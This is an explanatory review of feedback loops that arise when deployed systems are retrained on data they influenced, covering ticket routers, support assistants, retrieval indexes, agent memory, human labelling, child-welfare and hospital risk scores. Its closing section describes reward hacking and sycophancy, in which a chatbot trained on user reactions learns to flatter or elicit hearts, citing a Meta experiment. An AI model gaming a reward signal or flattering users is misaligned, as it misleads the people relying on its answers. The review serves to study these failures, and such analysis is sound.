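Whether retraining repeats a mistake depends on how often staff correct that kind of ticket. Suppose a router misroutes 20 of 100 tickets, 10 of them refund requests and 10 questions about tax receipts, and staff reassign 9 of the refund requests but only 3 of the tax questions. A router retrained to pick the team that most often closes each kind of ticket will then send refund requests to the right team but still send tax questions to the wrong one. With the same mix of tickets the next month, true accuracy rises to 90%, but the log shows 97% because staff reassign only 3 tickets. Further retraining changes nothing,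 because the wrong team still closes 7 of the 10 tax questions.

### What users' complaints revealed at NVIDIA

Users' ratings can expose some of the errors that staff or software miss. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes using such ratings to improve NVInfo, an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees. Its router sends each question to one of seven components specialised in subjects such as holidays, company policies and cafeteria menus. In three months the team collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. At the reported rate of about 2,000 questions a week, users rated fewer than 5% of questions.

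The team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to routing. For example, the router sent a question about the number of vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, and the employee got no answer. An estimated 16 more complaints came from a step that rewords questions before the search. It had expanded "RESS", the abbreviation for NVIDIA's real estate and site services group, to "Resource". The team went on to retrain these two steps, which together accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints.

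To find further routing errors, the team had a language model judge the router's choices. The model flagged 140 choices as wrong, but only 32 of them were. The paper reports that the model detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is actually the share of its flags that were false alarms (108 of 140).

The team combined the 32 corrected examples with 729 others and removed duplicates, leaving 685, of which it used 60% for training and 40% for testing. It then fine-tuned a smaller model, that is, trained an existing model further on a specialised data set.

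| Router | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Small, 8 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Small, after fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

The new router was therefore faster and cheaper but no more accurate. Even the 96% may not reflect true accuracy. The number of uncorrected examples, 729, equals the number of thumbs-up ratings, which suggests that the team took a satisfied user as evidence of a correct route. If so, 729 of the 761 labels were the original router's own choices, and it would score about 96% whether or not those choices were correct. The small model could match that score by imitating the original router, including any unreported mistakes.

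The test of the rewording step was even further from real use. The team chose four real errors and had a larger language model write 5,000 similar examples. Accuracy on a held-back tenth of these rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. This measures how well the new model handles invented variations on four mistakes, but the next mistakes employees encounter may be different.

### Updating what the router reads

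A router can also change without training. In *FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026), researchers at Huawei kept the routing model fixed and updated the text it used to make decisions. Their system routes developers' questions to four assistants that specialise in cloud services, AI accelerators, server hardware and a mobile operating system. Each assistant has a profile with a short description and a list of questions it has answered well.

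For each new question, the routing model reads each assistant's description and the most similar questions from each assistant's list, then picks an assistant. A judge scores the assistant's reply from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the system adds the question to that assistant's list, and after every 20 additions a language model rewrites the description. Better profiles should improve routing, which should then add better examples to the lists.

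So that assistants the router seldom picks can still build up their profiles, FlyRoute also sends each question to up to two others while it collects examples. This is a form of exploration, which means trying options that the model does not rank highest in order to learn about them. An assistant with *n* saved successes has an uncertainty of

1 / (1 + √*n*),

and the system multiplies this by a measure of how closely the question resembles those successes. It also gives some extra weight to questions that are less repetitive. With equal resemblance, an assistant with 4 successes has an uncertainty of 1/3 and one with 100 has an uncertainty of 1/11, so the system tries the first one sooner.

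Li and colleagues started each assistant with five example questions, replayed 7,211 questions from the company's records, and tested routing on 1,298 others.

| Questions replayed | Accuracy in all domains | Accuracy for server hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.04% | 69.05% |
| 500 | 84.05% | 64.63% |
| 1,000 | 85.13% | 68.71% |
| 2,000 | 85.75% | 72.11% |
| 7,211 | 89.83% | 81.29% |

After 500 questions, overall accuracy had risen by 6 points, but the router was sending 13 more of the 294 server questions to the wrong assistant. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have missed this. Routing of server questions had recovered by the time the system had replayed 2,000 questions, but a quiet help desk could take months to receive that many.

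The judge was the same language model as the router. If that model mistakes a server question for a cloud question, it may also approve a plausible reply from the cloud assistant. In this test, however, the judge made little difference. Final accuracy was 88.44% without it and 88.52% without exploration. The first profiles already led to the right assistant for 78% of questions, so most of the examples would have been useful even unfiltered. The questions came from a log, so the test left out how users would react to the new routing. The assistants also stayed largely the same, although the system was meant for assistants that change.

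### Annotations collected during live support

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which Airbnb collected judgements from its support staff while they worked, instead of inferring success from closed tickets. The pilot involved 40 staff members serving customers in the United States and covered more than 5,000 cases. For each case, the system showed a staff member two draft replies. The staff member recorded which draft they preferred, whether they would use it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and which needed documents the search had missed.

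Clicks and ratings cover only documents that the system showed. When a staff member names a document missing from the results, the retriever gets a positive example that clicks and ratings can't provide. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the judgements about missing documents when staff recorded them during the case, but only 63.9% when staff recorded them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to agreement on the other judgements.

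The company used the annotations to retrain its retriever, its model for ranking the retrieved documents, and the language model that writes the drafts. It compared these retrained models with the originals and with models retrained on annotations people made offline from old logs and simulated cases.

| Measure | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
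| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first 75 results, and precision@8 is the share of the top eight results that are relevant. With the improvement in precision, the language model received about 3.3 relevant documents out of eight instead of 2.9. Offline annotations alone produced about half of the improvement in recall and 70% of the improvement in precision, so live data collection accounts for only part of the gain. The live process also shortened the time between updates from three months to weeks.

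The gain also depended on a language model that filtered out inconsistent annotations, for example when someone marked a policy as irrelevant but relied on it in her reply. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the retriever and ranking model, and 34.5% of those meant for the system's language model. Without the filter, recall was 0.670 and precision was 0.394, the same as with offline annotations.

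The test may also have favoured the live annotations. Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 90% of them and tested on the most recent 10%. Unlike the models trained offline, the models trained on live annotations had learned from the same process that supplied the test's right answers. A relevant document that neither the search nor the staff member found would also be missing from the test.

### When staff prefer the worse-sourced draft

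The language model learned different things depending on which staff judgements it was trained on. The team compared training only on drafts that staff had clearly preferred with training on drafts that staff had both preferred and adopted.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Preferred drafts | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Preferred and adopted drafts | 0.718 | 0.137 |

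Training on preferences alone made the drafts more helpful by the team's measure but their citations less accurate. Requiring adoption as well removed most of the gain in helpfulness but improved the citations. This may be because staff compare drafts partly by how well they read, but check the sources more carefully before sending a draft to a customer.

Citation correctness is the Jaccard overlap between the references the model cited and those a person chose. If each cites four documents and they share one, the score is 1/7, or 0.14, so even the best model usually cited different documents from the person. The helpfulness score came partly from GPT-4 and partly from a model trained on staff preferences, so it may exaggerate the benefit of training on preferences.

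In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies in 60% of cases and the original's in 33%. The adoption rate rose by 4.5%, though staff may adopt a draft partly because it is already in front of them.

The pilot compared models before and after retraining. It did not follow many rounds in which staff judged drafts from models trained on the staff's earlier judgements, so it can't show whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse. Retraining on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, gave 8% higher precision on older cases and 4% higher precision on recent ones. This result is relevant to longer use and fits the theoretical finding that adding to a data set is safer than replacing it.

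### Machine-written answers in the index

If the software indexes closed tickets for later searches, the machine-written drafts that staff send enter the index and can influence later answers.

In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues simulated this process with 200 questions from each of four public question sets. They began with an index of human-written documents. Five language models answered each question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the index. In each later round, the models answered again using the documents the search returned, and the researchers added the new answers to the index.

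At first, this improved the searches. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a question, found a correct answer in its top five results for 82% of trivia questions, up from 62.5%. But between the first and tenth rounds, this success rate, averaged across search methods, fell by about 21% on one question set and 19% on another. The models' answers nevertheless stayed about as accurate as before.

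The two results are compatible because the effect of the change depended on whether the models answered a question correctly. Copies of right answers filled the top results, while copies of wrong answers pushed out human-written documents that contained the right one. By the tenth round, the top results almost always included the correct answer to questions the models got right and almost never included it for questions they got wrong. Very few questions still changed from right to wrong or back.

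In a company with such an index, an employee who doubted a wrong answer and searched for a source would mostly find the same mistake repeated.

After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Much of this follows from the simulation's design. If each model added one answer per question in every round, the index held about 50 machine-written texts on each question by the end, enough to fill the top 50. The simulation also added no new human-written documents, whereas support staff normally keep writing them.

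The first round is better evidence that search methods favour machine-written text, because it had only five machine-written answers per question. On one question set, these answers took 81% of the top five places with a neural retriever, which compares texts by learned representations of their meaning, but 34% with BM25. Chen and colleagues note that the machine-written answers may simply have been more relevant, since the models wrote them in response to the questions.

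### Retrievers that favour machine-written text

Researchers have to compare texts with the same meaning to separate relevance from preference. In 2023, Dai and others had the language model Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages, then put both versions in one collection. They found that neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten version higher. They called this source bias.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result and asked where the preference came from. They tested retrievers before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a large general-purpose data set that developers commonly use to train search systems. The table shows scores out of 100 for the top result from one retriever, Contriever. Most questions had only one relevant passage, so each score is roughly the percentage of questions for which that version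 of the passage ranked first.

| Collection | Contriever | Human-written version | Machine-written version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | Before fine-tuning | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| | After fine-tuning | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| General questions | Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| | After fine-tuning | 25.9 | 32.5 |

Fine-tuning reversed Contriever's preference on both collections. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before training on MS MARCO, but all those tested favoured machine-written text afterwards. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which covers 13 retrievers and 14 data sets, also links this bias to training on examples of relevant passages.

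It is less clear why this training has the effect. An earlier hypothesis was that retrievers favour the predictable wording typical of language models. But Xion and Nejdl measured predictability from the retrievers' internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance.

In the same study, fine-tuning a retriever on machine-written passages also produced a strong bias toward them. A support system could therefore contain two connected loops. Machine-written replies enter the index, and if developers later train the retriever on that index, it may rank later machine-written replies higher. The experiment covered only the second step, using passages that another model had rewritten, so it does not show how quickly the two loops would reinforce each other in a working help desk.

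### Assistants that copy their own past cases

The effect of a stored reply also depends on how closely later replies follow it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with three agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and can look up their own earlier work. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned routes for a self-driving car, and the third identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each began with 100 or 180 stored cases and retrieved the most similar ones for every new task.

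When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. This helps if the stored output was right but spreads the error if it was wrong. The researchers compared four rules for what to store.

| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
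| Those a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those that matched the known right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

When the health-records agent stored every case, it accumulated about 2,400 and did worse than with its original 100. Storing only the cases that a language model approved improved its results considerably, but made the driving agent do worse than if it had stored nothing new. Only checking cases against known answers before storing them helped in all three tasks.

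To test whether errors built up, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs widened over time when the agent stored every case or only those a language model approved, as we would expect if each copied error became an example for later tasks.

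Deleting bad cases later requires an equally reliable check. The researchers removed cases that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they judged results against the known answers, accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67% for network attacks and from 38.89% to 42.65% for health records. When a language model judged the results, deletion helped slightly with health records, but accuracy for network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. Support companies seldom know the right answer to every case, and a company that counts a customer's silence as a resolution would filter its system's memory with a much weaker check.

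### Rules inferred from earlier mistakes

Some agents also store general rules that they infer from past cases. Suppose the help desk assistant concludes that it should reset the VPN profile whenever a connection fails. It follows this rule on later tickets, some of which close because employees give up. When it reviews the closed tickets, it finds many resets and few alternatives, and infers the same rule again. Deleting the original rule would not prevent this, because the tickets would remain.

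Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose keeping records of past tasks but discarding inferred rules after each use, so the agent must work out new guidance for the next task. Over ten rounds of simulated household tasks and online shopping, they compared this design with one that kept the rules, measuring success rates on tasks the agents had not practised.

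| Language model | Tasks | Rules discarded | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules helped in all four comparisons, and it helped the model with the lower success rates most. This result supports the design more firmly than it supports the proposed explanation. As evidence of error reproduction, Wang and colleagues report associations between earlier and later rules, which do not prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Their design also leaves part of the feedback loop in place, because the records it keeps include actions the agent took under discarded rules.

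## Staff decisions and treated outcomes as training labels

In the experiments on agents' memory, comparison with known right answers was the only filter that helped with every task. Most companies and hospitals have to get those answers from the system's users or from what later happens to the customer or patient. The system can affect both, because a suggestion may influence the judgement it then stores as correct, and a prediction may lead staff to act in ways that change the outcome.

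### Suggestions that become the right answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much suggestions change the labels people choose. Its main test used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of friends and family. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. An excerpt received a label if at least three of its five readers chose it.

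Without suggestions, a majority of the five readers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With the suggestions on screen, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, and it made little difference whether the readers knew that the suggestions came from an AI. All five readers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

The researchers then treated each set of majority labels as the correct answers and calculated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both tests, so the higher scores came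 entirely from the change in labels.

Suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. The control group labeled 4 excerpts as showing people who based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text labeled 19 that way.

Some of this change may be an improvement, since a suggestion may point out a fitting label that a person choosing among 20 can overlook. The crowdworkers had not agreed closely with one another to begin with, so there was no firm truth to compare either set of labels with. But a company that tests its model against labels the model has influenced cannot tell whether the labels have become more accurate or have only moved closer to the model's suggestions.

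The usual signs of careless work would not have revealed the problem either. People given suggestions took no less time than the control group, felt more confident, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. Checking with a second model might not help much, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with people working alone. The effect may be smaller among specialists or on tasks with clearer answers.

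The tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called *anchoring*. What it does to a loop depends on how many judgements remain independent. Suppose support staff working alone would mark 10% of messages as complaints, while a model marks 20%. When staff review the model's labels, they accept 80% of them without further thought and judge a random 20% of messages for themselves. The share they record is

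(0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 18%.

A model that reproduces this share starts the next round at 18%, its successor starts at 16.4%, and later models approach 10%, so anchoring slows the correction but does not stop it.

If each round of training also adds its own error, however, the excess never disappears. It approaches a limit that depends on the share of human labels, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. In the example, staff have approved every label, but only the one-fifth that they judged for themselves count as human labels.

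### Staff who overrode wrong scores

Staff don't always follow a system's recommendations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. When the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

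A software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some of its scores were too high or too low, usually only slightly. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% when it was correct or too high. Later visits supported these decisions. Of the investigated cases in this range, social workers opened more than half of those with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others.

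Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Many of the mistakenly marked cases probably still had fairly high risks, so not all of those investigations were errors. Below the highest scores, staff treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. Using the county's decisions as training labels would therefore have corrected many underestimates but left many overestimates in place.

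The staff took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases whose recalculated scores fell in the mandatory range, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study can't show whether people who started later would do as well. Schroeder's crowdworkers had only the excerpt and the suggestion. A staff decision is therefore most useful as a label when it draws on information the model did not have.

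An override doesn't always mean the recommendation was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast *automation bias*, in which people follow a recommendation despite available evidence against it, with *algorithm aversion*, in which they stop trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes. When staff decisions are used as labels, automation bias causes the system's errors to be recorded as correct, and algorithm aversion causes some correct recommendations to be recorded as errors. Some overrides are also unrelated to accuracy. Hotline staff consider whether the county has recently investigated the family and how many investigations it has the capacity to carry out, so if a model were trained to predict their decisions, its predictions would partly reflect the county's workload.

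The county trained the tool on records from 2010 to 2014, before any of its staff saw a score. The study does not cover a retrained model.

### Learning from the best support staff

In customer support, staff replies can become training data. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and staff could edit or ignore its suggestions. Its developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving more weight to conversations handled by top performers.

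The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Because the company could train only a few people at a time, members of the same team received access in different months. The researchers compared the change in each person's work after getting access with the change over the same period among colleagues without access. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

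With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average (14% in the paper's first version). The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems resolved per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

This pattern suggests that the assistant spread the methods of the best staff to everyone else. The wording of low-skilled and high-skilled staff also became more alike, mostly because the less skilled staff changed theirs. Their similarity score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. So far, the loop works as its developer intended.

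Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about later rounds of training, because the developer continues to train the assistant on top performers' conversations. Top performers came to follow its suggestions as quickly as their colleagues did, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. The researchers think top performers may accept an adequate suggestion instead of working out a better answer. Later versions of the assistant would then have fewer original solutions to learn from and might handle new problems less well.

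They found no sign of this during the study. Staff who received the assistant later, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had. But the study period was short, the company's products changed little, and an average over all conversations could hide a decline on new problems. The assistant's design also gave some protection, because it made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data, so staff still had to find their own answers to the most unfamiliar questions.

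Even when the suggestions are turned off for a while, staff may still write replies influenced by the assistant. During software outages, people who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before its introduction, and the improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that staff had learned from the assistant in ways that help their work.

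The researchers suggest paying people for the training data they contribute. One manager told them that some support centres already ask skilled staff to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

### Why top performers may do worse

A later randomised experiment at Alibaba found a similar split, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain differently in *Generative AI in Action*. They tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat about an order. On average, staff worked faster and customers gave higher ratings. Lower performers gained most, while customers of the top performers gave lower ratings and came back with the same problem more often.

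Ni and colleagues think the cause there was disruption to top performers' routines. Staff handled several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant in a chat, they spent more time away from that chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, because top performers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. If disruption is the cause, asking experts to check suggestions more carefully could make the problem worse.

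Ratings rose across all staff, but the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Assisted chats would therefore get better training labels than unassisted ones if the labels came from ratings, but similar labels if they came from repeat contacts.

The assistant also changed the transcripts. Customers sent fewer pictures and wrote shorter, simpler messages, apparently because staff led more of the conversation. This saves customers effort, but the transcripts may give later models less of the customer's own account of the problem.

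### When treatment changes the outcome

If doctors act on a model's prediction, they can change whether a patient is admitted to hospital. The prediction can therefore affect an outcome label such as admission, even though staff cannot record an admission, as they can a judgement, merely by agreeing with the model.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency admission within a year. A hospital introduces a risk score and treats everyone who scores above 30%. The treatment halves the group's risk. A year later, the hospital refits the model on the new records, using the same patient characteristics as inputs but leaving out the treatment.

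| Version of the score | Patients it learned from | Predicted risk | Treatment | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated, before the score existed | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | Treated because of version 1 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | Untreated because of version 2 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Every version describes its own training data correctly but is wrong about the year doctors use it. The second version leads to 200 extra admissions for every 1,000 such patients. A routine accuracy check would have made the mistake more likely, because version 1 predicted 400 admissions and the hospital saw only 200.

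Combining the two years of data does not help if the records omit the treatment. The model would then learn a risk of 30%, which is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term *naive updating* for fitting a new score to recent data as if the old score had not affected them, then replacing the old score with the new one. The bias can also distort the estimated effect of a single cause of illness. Suppose a score correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, and doctors take their patients off the drug. People who had been prescribed it at the start of the year will then do fairly well, so a new model that links those prescriptions to admissions at the end of the year will underestimate the drug's danger.

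### Scores that settle and scores that swing

To follow many rounds of updating, Liley and colleagues treat each new score as a function *h* of the previous one:

next score = *h*(current score).

A higher score leads doctors to intervene more, which lowers the risk recorded in the next model's training data. So *h* slopes downwards, and exactly one score reproduces itself.

Suppose doctors adjust treatment gradually instead of using a threshold, and each percentage point on the score lowers the patient's risk by half a point. The next score is then 40% minus half the current one. Starting at 40%, the scores go to 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and eventually settle near 26.7%. If each point lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely.

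Liley and colleagues prove more generally that successive scores converge if treatment responds gently enough to the score and risk responds gently enough to treatment. If the slope of *h* at the self-reproducing score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values unless they start exactly at that score. The proof assumes smooth responses, so it doesn't cover the hospital with a 30% threshold, but that hospital's scores swing for a similar reason. Naive updating therefore becomes unstable when treatment is effective and doctors guide it closely by the score.

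A score can still mislead doctors after it settles. In the gradual example, 26.7% is the patient's risk after doctors have responded to that score. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 13 percentage points.

Accurate predictions can also lead staff to treat the wrong people. For example, a hospital might have two groups of 100 patients and enough staff to treat one group. Treatment lowers the first group's risk of admission from 40% to 20% and the second's from 30% to 25%. Using the first score, staff treat the first group, and 50 patients are admitted (20 + 30). The score refitted on those outcomes ranks the second group higher, at 30% against 20%, so staff treat that group instead, and 65 patients are admitted (40 + 25). Liley and colleagues prove that even when naive updating converges, it does not generally minimise bad outcomes for a given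 amount of treatment.

They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse results in use, because each version is used on a population that the previous one has affected. A hospital might then reject an improved model because of its recent record.

These mathematical results assume that each model learns only from the latest group of patients, that doctors respond to a given score the same way every time, and that treatments do not carry over to the next round. Real doctors vary in how they respond, and some treatments last for years. The proofs show that naive updating can fail even with perfect estimation, but not how often hospitals' scores swing or how many patients this has harmed.

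Updating a model does not cause this problem if nobody acts on its score. Liley and colleagues mention a heart surgery score that can help patients know what to expect without influencing whether they have the operation.

### Recording the treatment

The most direct remedy is to record what doctors did after seeing the score. A model with that information could learn that the patients in the first example have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it.

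Some hospital software already keeps part of the necessary record. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford that stores each prediction with its time and the patient data behind it, then adds the outcome when it becomes known, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge. To separate the prediction's effects from the patient's original risk, a hospital would also have to link each prediction to the treatment that followed.

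The Stanford team ran twelve models silently, meaning that doctors did not see the predictions. A first model tested this way cannot affect its own test results, but it can once doctors see its scores. Even if a replacement is then tested silently, the old model's scores still influence patients' care and can affect the replacement's results.

Even a complete treatment record may mislead if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that the data omit. Suppose half of the patients with a 40% predicted risk are visibly frail. Without treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would need admission. Doctors treat only the frail patients and halve their risk to 30%. In the records, 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones are admitted, so the treatment looks harmful. A model of untreated risk trained only on untreated patients will predict 20% for everyone, when the true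 average is 40%. This is the selective labels problem again, because the hospital observes untreated outcomes only for the patients doctors chose not to treat.

Statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without treatment can correct for frailty if somebody recorded it. Liley and colleagues note that a full model also requires knowing how doctors respond to scores, or measuring patients several times between the prediction and the outcome. Older data can help, but the analyst then has to decide why recent data differ. A fall in admissions from 40% to 20% could come from the treatment or from a mild winter, and naive updating amounts to always assuming a cause like the winter.

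### Keeping the old score in use

Another proposal keeps the old score in use alongside the new one. In the first example, doctors would still treat patients because version 1 puts their risk at 40%. Version 2 would estimate the 20% risk that remains after that treatment, and doctors would use it only to decide whether to do more. Its estimate would be correct because patients would still receive the treatment that version 1 prompted when version 2's training data was collected.

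Liley and colleagues call this *successive adjuvancy*, in a section that did not go through peer review. Under some conditions, repeatedly adding scores brings all patients towards the same level of risk, but this may cost far more than the hospital can afford. In other cases the scores behave chaotically. Doctors would also have to act on a growing series of scores in the right order.

Alternatively, the hospital could keep the score fixed and update the rules for treatment. It would specify what doctors should do at each level of risk, measure the results and adjust the rules. This makes the intervention known, but it takes decisions away from doctors and may bring the rules under medical-device regulation.

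Regulators face the same difficulty in judging updates. When the paper appeared in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed allowing models to change after approval if their developers monitored performance. Liley and colleagues thought this approach could be seriously flawed. In the first example, developers monitoring version 1 would have mistaken its success for overestimation, which would have prompted the harmful update.

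### Patients whose care ignores the score

A hospital could also choose a random group of patients and not score them. Their outcomes would show the risk without score-guided treatment, and random selection would make them comparable with everyone else. The hospital could train the next model on this group alone. Comparing the two groups would also show whether the score helps patients, as in a clinical trial.

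Leaving patients out can harm them. Suppose the hospital withholds scores for 100 patients from the first example, and doctors would not treat them without a score. About 40 will need emergency admission instead of 20. The hospital could then estimate their risk to within about 10 percentage points, barely enough to tell 40% from the treatment threshold of 30%. Leaving out 1,000 patients would reduce the margin of error to 3 points but lead to about 200 extra admissions.

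Doctors can still examine and treat the patients who are left out as they see fit, which reduces the harm. But the group's outcomes then reflect the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment. Ordinary care may also have changed if doctors have learned from earlier scores which patients to worry about, much as support staff retained some of what they had learned when they lost access to the system during outages.

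Liley and colleagues say that withholding a score's benefits requires careful ethical consideration, but they do not propose a limit. Withholding the score from a random group is easiest to justify when the score is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once evidence shows that the score prevents admissions, the hospital would be withholding a known benefit, and it would have to do so again for each update. When the treatment that follows a high score is more effective, the group's members lose more, and the other patients' outcomes become a worse guide to untreated risk.

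## Training language models on users' reactions

A company that runs a chatbot can predict which replies people will react well to, then train the chatbot to write more of them. A hospital does the opposite with predictions when it uses its risk score to prevent the outcome that the score predicts.

The process usually has four steps. First, the company logs reactions such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a decision to keep chatting. Second, it trains a *reward model* to estimate how likely the latest reply in a conversation is to get a good reaction. Third, the chatbot writes several replies to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The company needs a reward model because training produces far more replies than users could rate. Fourth, the company compares the new version with the old one in a live A/B test. If reactions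 improve, it releases the new version, and conversations with that version supply the next round of data.

This process can produce *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. A common result is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. The live test may not detect either, because it often measures the same kind of reaction that the chatbot has just learned to elicit.

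### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can react to a reply with a heart ("Love"). Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a small language model on a million examples to predict hearts. They raised the share of hearted replies in these examples to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from.

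They first checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. Its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that the reward model can compare ordinary versions, but weaker evidence about a chatbot trained to raise the score, because such training pushes the chatbot toward any kind of reply the reward model overrates.

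The team then trained three versions of a larger model. For all three, the training score gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, each measured by its own reward model. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version wrote four replies to every prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. A penalty kept it from moving too far from its starting point. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

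| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37% for that version and from 1% to 19% for the version with the smaller weight. These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them.

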